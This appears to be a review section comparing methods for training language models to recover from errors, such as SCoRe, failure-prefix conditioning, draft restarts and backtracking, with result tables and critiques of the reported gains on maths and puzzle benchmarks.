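The obvious way to teach correction is to show a model wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on the MATH problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. In one version, they trained the model on its own revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. In another, they trained it on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problems. They repeated both versions with added examples in which the first and second answers were both right.

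| Training examples | First answer (% right) | Second answer | Wrong to right (% of all problems) | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

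A model trained only on successful revisions never learns when to leave an answer alone, and this one changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer was kept taught the models to change very little. In the last row, the second answer was never better or worse than the first.

Imitation also taught the model to correct mistakes it had made before training, but training changes which mistakes a model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own new ones.

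Kumar and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning on the model's current answers, in a method called SCoRe. The model answers, reads a message that there might be an error, and answers again. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. This prevents the model from simply improving its first answer and then repeating it. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

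reward for the second answer = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which re-ran SCoRe for comparison with a newer method, set α to 10. The reward is then 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for two wrong answers, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Whatever the first answer was, a right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one, so the bonus mostly gives the second answer more weight.

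SCoRe improved the change in accuracy from first to second answer by 15.6 percentage points on MATH and by 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Most of the improvement on MATH came from eliminating a loss, since Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points by revising its answers before it was trained and gained about 4.4 afterward.

### Restarting after a rejected draft

SCoRe trains a model to revise its drafts, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to discard wrong ones entirely. They chose 40,000 maths problems that a small Llama model solved less than half the time, and collected drafts from five open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-20B itself.

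Every training example began with GPT-OSS-20B checking a draft, and the researchers kept only checks that reached the right verdict. After a verdict of "incorrect", they added a remark that the model needed to rethink the problem, followed by a correct solution that GPT-OSS-20B had written from scratch. After a verdict of "correct", the example reused the draft's answer. The researchers trained the model on 40,000 examples of each kind.

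The table shows its accuracy on the four sets of competition problems, each with 10 to 21 problems. The last column shows the untrained model's accuracy when the prompt did not ask it to check the draft.

| Test | Clean start, untrained (% right) | Wrong draft, untrained | Wrong draft, trained | Wrong draft, untrained, no request to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9 | 17.5 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
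| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 46.6 |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 30.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 42.3 |

Training produced a large gain on AIME 2024, but that set has only 10 problems, and scores on the other three sets improved much less. Leaving one instruction out of the prompt improved the untrained model's score as much as training did on AIME 2024, and far more on the other sets. The problem therefore came largely from the prompt, and training on 80,000 examples was a poor way to fix it.

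The restart was also incomplete. In runs where the trained model had declared the draft incorrect, it scored 52.9% on AIME 2024, about the same as the untrained model from a clean start. On the other three sets, it scored 10 to 13 points below the untrained model's clean-start results. The model learned to imitate solutions written without a draft in the prompt, but when it writes its own, the draft and the check are still in its context. A program could provide a clean start by waiting for the verdict and then sending the model only the problem.

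The trained model also accepted many wrong drafts. If it almost never succeeded after accepting one, its scores imply that it rejected roughly three quarters of the wrong drafts on AIME 2024 and only half on AIME 2025.

The trained model also no longer benefited from correct drafts when it had one attempt at each problem. With five attempts, it solved 84% to 91% of the problems at least once, compared with 95% to 100% before training. So it could often still reach the answer, but no longer reliably, even when the draft contained it.

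### Practising from wrong beginnings

Reinforcement learning can also start a model in the middle of a failing attempt. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* because ordinary training had stopped working on easy problems. If a model solves a problem 127 times out of 128, a group of 16 answers has an 88% chance of containing no mistake. All the answers then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

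They used DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and found 2,147 MATH problems that it solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem they took one of the rare wrong answers, cut it at 10% intervals from 10% to 90% of its length, and measured how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from each cut. They kept the opening with a success rate closest to 50% and trained the model to reach the right answer from there.

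Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems. Cutting every wrong answer at half its length, without measuring anything, worked nearly as well (44.3%). When the gains levelled off, a second round with fresh wrong answers from the improved model added another half a percentage point.

To test recovery, Kim and colleagues took 131 MATH-500 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They gave each model the first 10% to 90% of one of its own wrong answers and sampled 32 continuations from each point. All the models did worse as the wrong opening grew longer, but the ones trained on wrong openings declined more slowly throughout. The researchers repeated the test with right answers. These are the results with 30% of an answer supplied:

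| Training | No opening (% right) | Wrong opening | Right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| The same problems from the start | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Wrong openings with about 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Wrong openings cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

A wrong opening cost the untrained model 12 points and the last model only about 3. The trained models also gained less from right openings, which Kim and colleagues describe as a mild trade-off. It is close to a mathematical necessity. In chains that end wrong, the chance of success partway through, *V*, is on average Var(*V*) / (1 − *p*) below the clean-start chance *p*. That formula has a counterpart for chains that end right:

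average of *V* over right chains = *p* + Var(*V*) / *p*

The same variance appears in both. If training makes the outcome less settled after the first 30% of the text, the model loses less from its wrong openings and also gains less from its right ones. (The formulas hold for a single problem, so averages over many problems need not match them exactly.)

Most of the gain in accuracy could come from the difficulty of the training problems rather than from better recovery. Training on new problems of medium difficulty brought nearly the same average accuracy, 44.0%, but left the model more vulnerable to wrong openings than before. Both methods gave the model problems that it solved about half the time.

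### Wrong answers in the training prompts

Nam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models without long reasoning not to be misled by wrong answers in a conversation. They put wrong answers into the prompts and rewarded the models for answering correctly anyway. The training used either school science questions or questions about what people think and feel. They then tested the models on similar questions and four other tests.

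They report that, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this improved accuracy by a relative 43% after wrong replies from the assistant and 60% after a wrong suggestion from the user. Averaging their published scores gives a rise from about 41% to 56% in the first case (16 percentage points) and from 33% to 52% in the second (20 points). The first rise is a relative gain closer to 38% than the reported 43%.

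The gains were also uneven. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, improved a lot on the social questions but not on the science and general-knowledge tests. On GPQA-Diamond, with three wrong replies in the conversation, it scored 17.7% after the new training and 16.2% after ordinary training. In a separate test without wrong replies, the untrained model scored 43.4% on its first attempt.

Some of the improvement may come from models learning to assume that suggested answers are wrong. Gemma-2-2B's score on GPQA-Diamond with three wrong replies rose from 4.0% to 33.8%, almost exactly the 33.3% expected from ruling out the suggested option and guessing among the other three. In the test without wrong replies, the trained model got only 14.1% right on its first attempt. A model that learned this shortcut would do badly when the suggested answer is right, so a fair test of the training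 has to include correct suggestions.

### Learning from failed branches

The methods discussed so far all leave the failed text in the context. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide when to abandon a branch, which a program then removes. At each turn, the model writes one more step, gives its final answer, or names an earlier step to return to. If it names a step, the program deletes everything after that step and can leave a short note about the failure so that the model does not repeat it.

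The model first learns from correct solutions. It then explores on its own, and an exact checker marks the steps that break the rules or lead to dead ends. These failures become training examples that teach the model to return to the last point from which a solution is still possible. If it doesn't go back that far, it stays on a branch with no solution, while going back further discards correct steps.

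Compared with training on correct solutions alone, this method raised the share of problems solved by 72.7 percentage points when a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to find its way through a graph and could see only the next possible moves. The gain was 17 to 18 points on 4-by-4 Sudoku, 14 to 27 when each Sudoku step came with a written explanation, and 13 in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks.

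The gain on the graphs is so large partly because a model trained only on successful paths has had no examples of what to do at a dead end. Failure is also easy to recognise in this task, because the model either has no moves left or has reached a forbidden point. Ordinary maths problems give no such signal, and no exact checker could label their failed branches for training.

*EvoThink* (Dai, Xin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of training, using ordinary chains of thought. In the first, the model splits its own chain into attempts that each reach a conclusion, deletes any attempt that repeats the previous attempt's conclusion, and then trains on the shortened chains. The deletions remove both repeated wrong attempts and needless confirmations of right ones.

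The second kind uses problems that the model gets wrong in all six attempts. The researchers choose the attempt with the most distinct conclusions and keep all of it. They add "But is this correct? I think I missed something." and have the model write a transition to the known correct answer. The model is then trained to prefer the extended chain to the original. Attempts with many distinct conclusions made better training material than attempts with few.

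For QwQ-32B, the results on two of the four tests were:

| Training | AIME 2024 (% right) | Tokens | MATH-500 (% right) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 7,290 | 87.6 | 4,289 |
| Deleting repeats | 50.8 | 6,225 | 86.0 | 2,406 |
| Wrong-to-right chains | 55.8 | 8,019 | 90.1 | 4,718 |
| Both | 52.5 | 6,299 | 89.5 | 3,016 |

Training on chains without repeats shortened the model's output on MATH-500 by 44% with little change in accuracy, so the repeated attempts seem to have been mostly unnecessary. Training on the wrong-to-right chains improved accuracy more. But Dai and colleagues measured only final answers, which would also improve if the model made fewer mistakes to begin with. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training on longer chains mainly reduced these initial mistakes.

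Some of the starting scores are also low. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 before this training, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 28.4% for the same model. Part of its rise to 35.8% may therefore come from overcoming something in the set-up that lowered its starting score.

### Do the gains carry over?

The methods reward different things and train on different errors:

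| Study | What the training rewards | Source of the errors in training | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Correcting a finished answer | The model itself | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ignoring a rejected draft | Five models, including itself | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Kim and colleagues | A right answer from a wrong opening | The model itself | 1.5 billion parameters |
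| Nam and colleagues | A right answer despite wrong ones in the prompt | Inserted | 4 billion parameters |
| Beresnev and colleagues | Going back to the last usable step | The model itself | 4 billion parameters |
| Dai and colleagues | Leaving a wrong chain, and not repeating conclusions | The model itself | 32 billion parameters |

Training a model to ignore inserted errors does not seem to help it much with its own errors. Nam and colleagues let their trained models make up to three attempts at each question, with their own earlier answers in the conversation. On GPQA-Diamond, two of the three models scored only about one point higher than the versions with ordinary training, while the third, Gemma-2-2B, scored eight points higher. The researchers point out that a model must both resist its earlier answers and solve a problem it has just failed, and their training addresses only the first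 difficulty. Training on a model's own errors avoids the mismatch between inserted errors and real ones, provided that the errors are recent, as they were in SCoRe and the second round of failure-prefix training.

Whether the benefit carries over to harder problems is less certain. Dai and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, another small reasoning model, on wrong-to-right chains from earlier AIME competitions, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 29.2% to 37.5%. When the chains came from the easier MATH problems, it reached only 30.0%, so most of the benefit apparently depended on practising with similar problems. Kim and colleagues' models, trained on MATH, did improve on competition problems, gaining 4.7 points on AIME 2024 and 3.1 on AIME 2025, but only 1.2 on HMMT 2025, the hardest of their tests.

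The biggest gap in the evidence is how the effect of training varies with model size. Dai and colleagues found gains at 32 billion parameters but did not measure recovery separately. Cheng and colleagues trained only GPT-OSS-20B, which they chose because wrong drafts harmed it badly even after it had rejected them. Nemotron-32B had no such training and still recovered after rejecting a draft, so the same restart examples might help it little and could still make it worse at using correct drafts.
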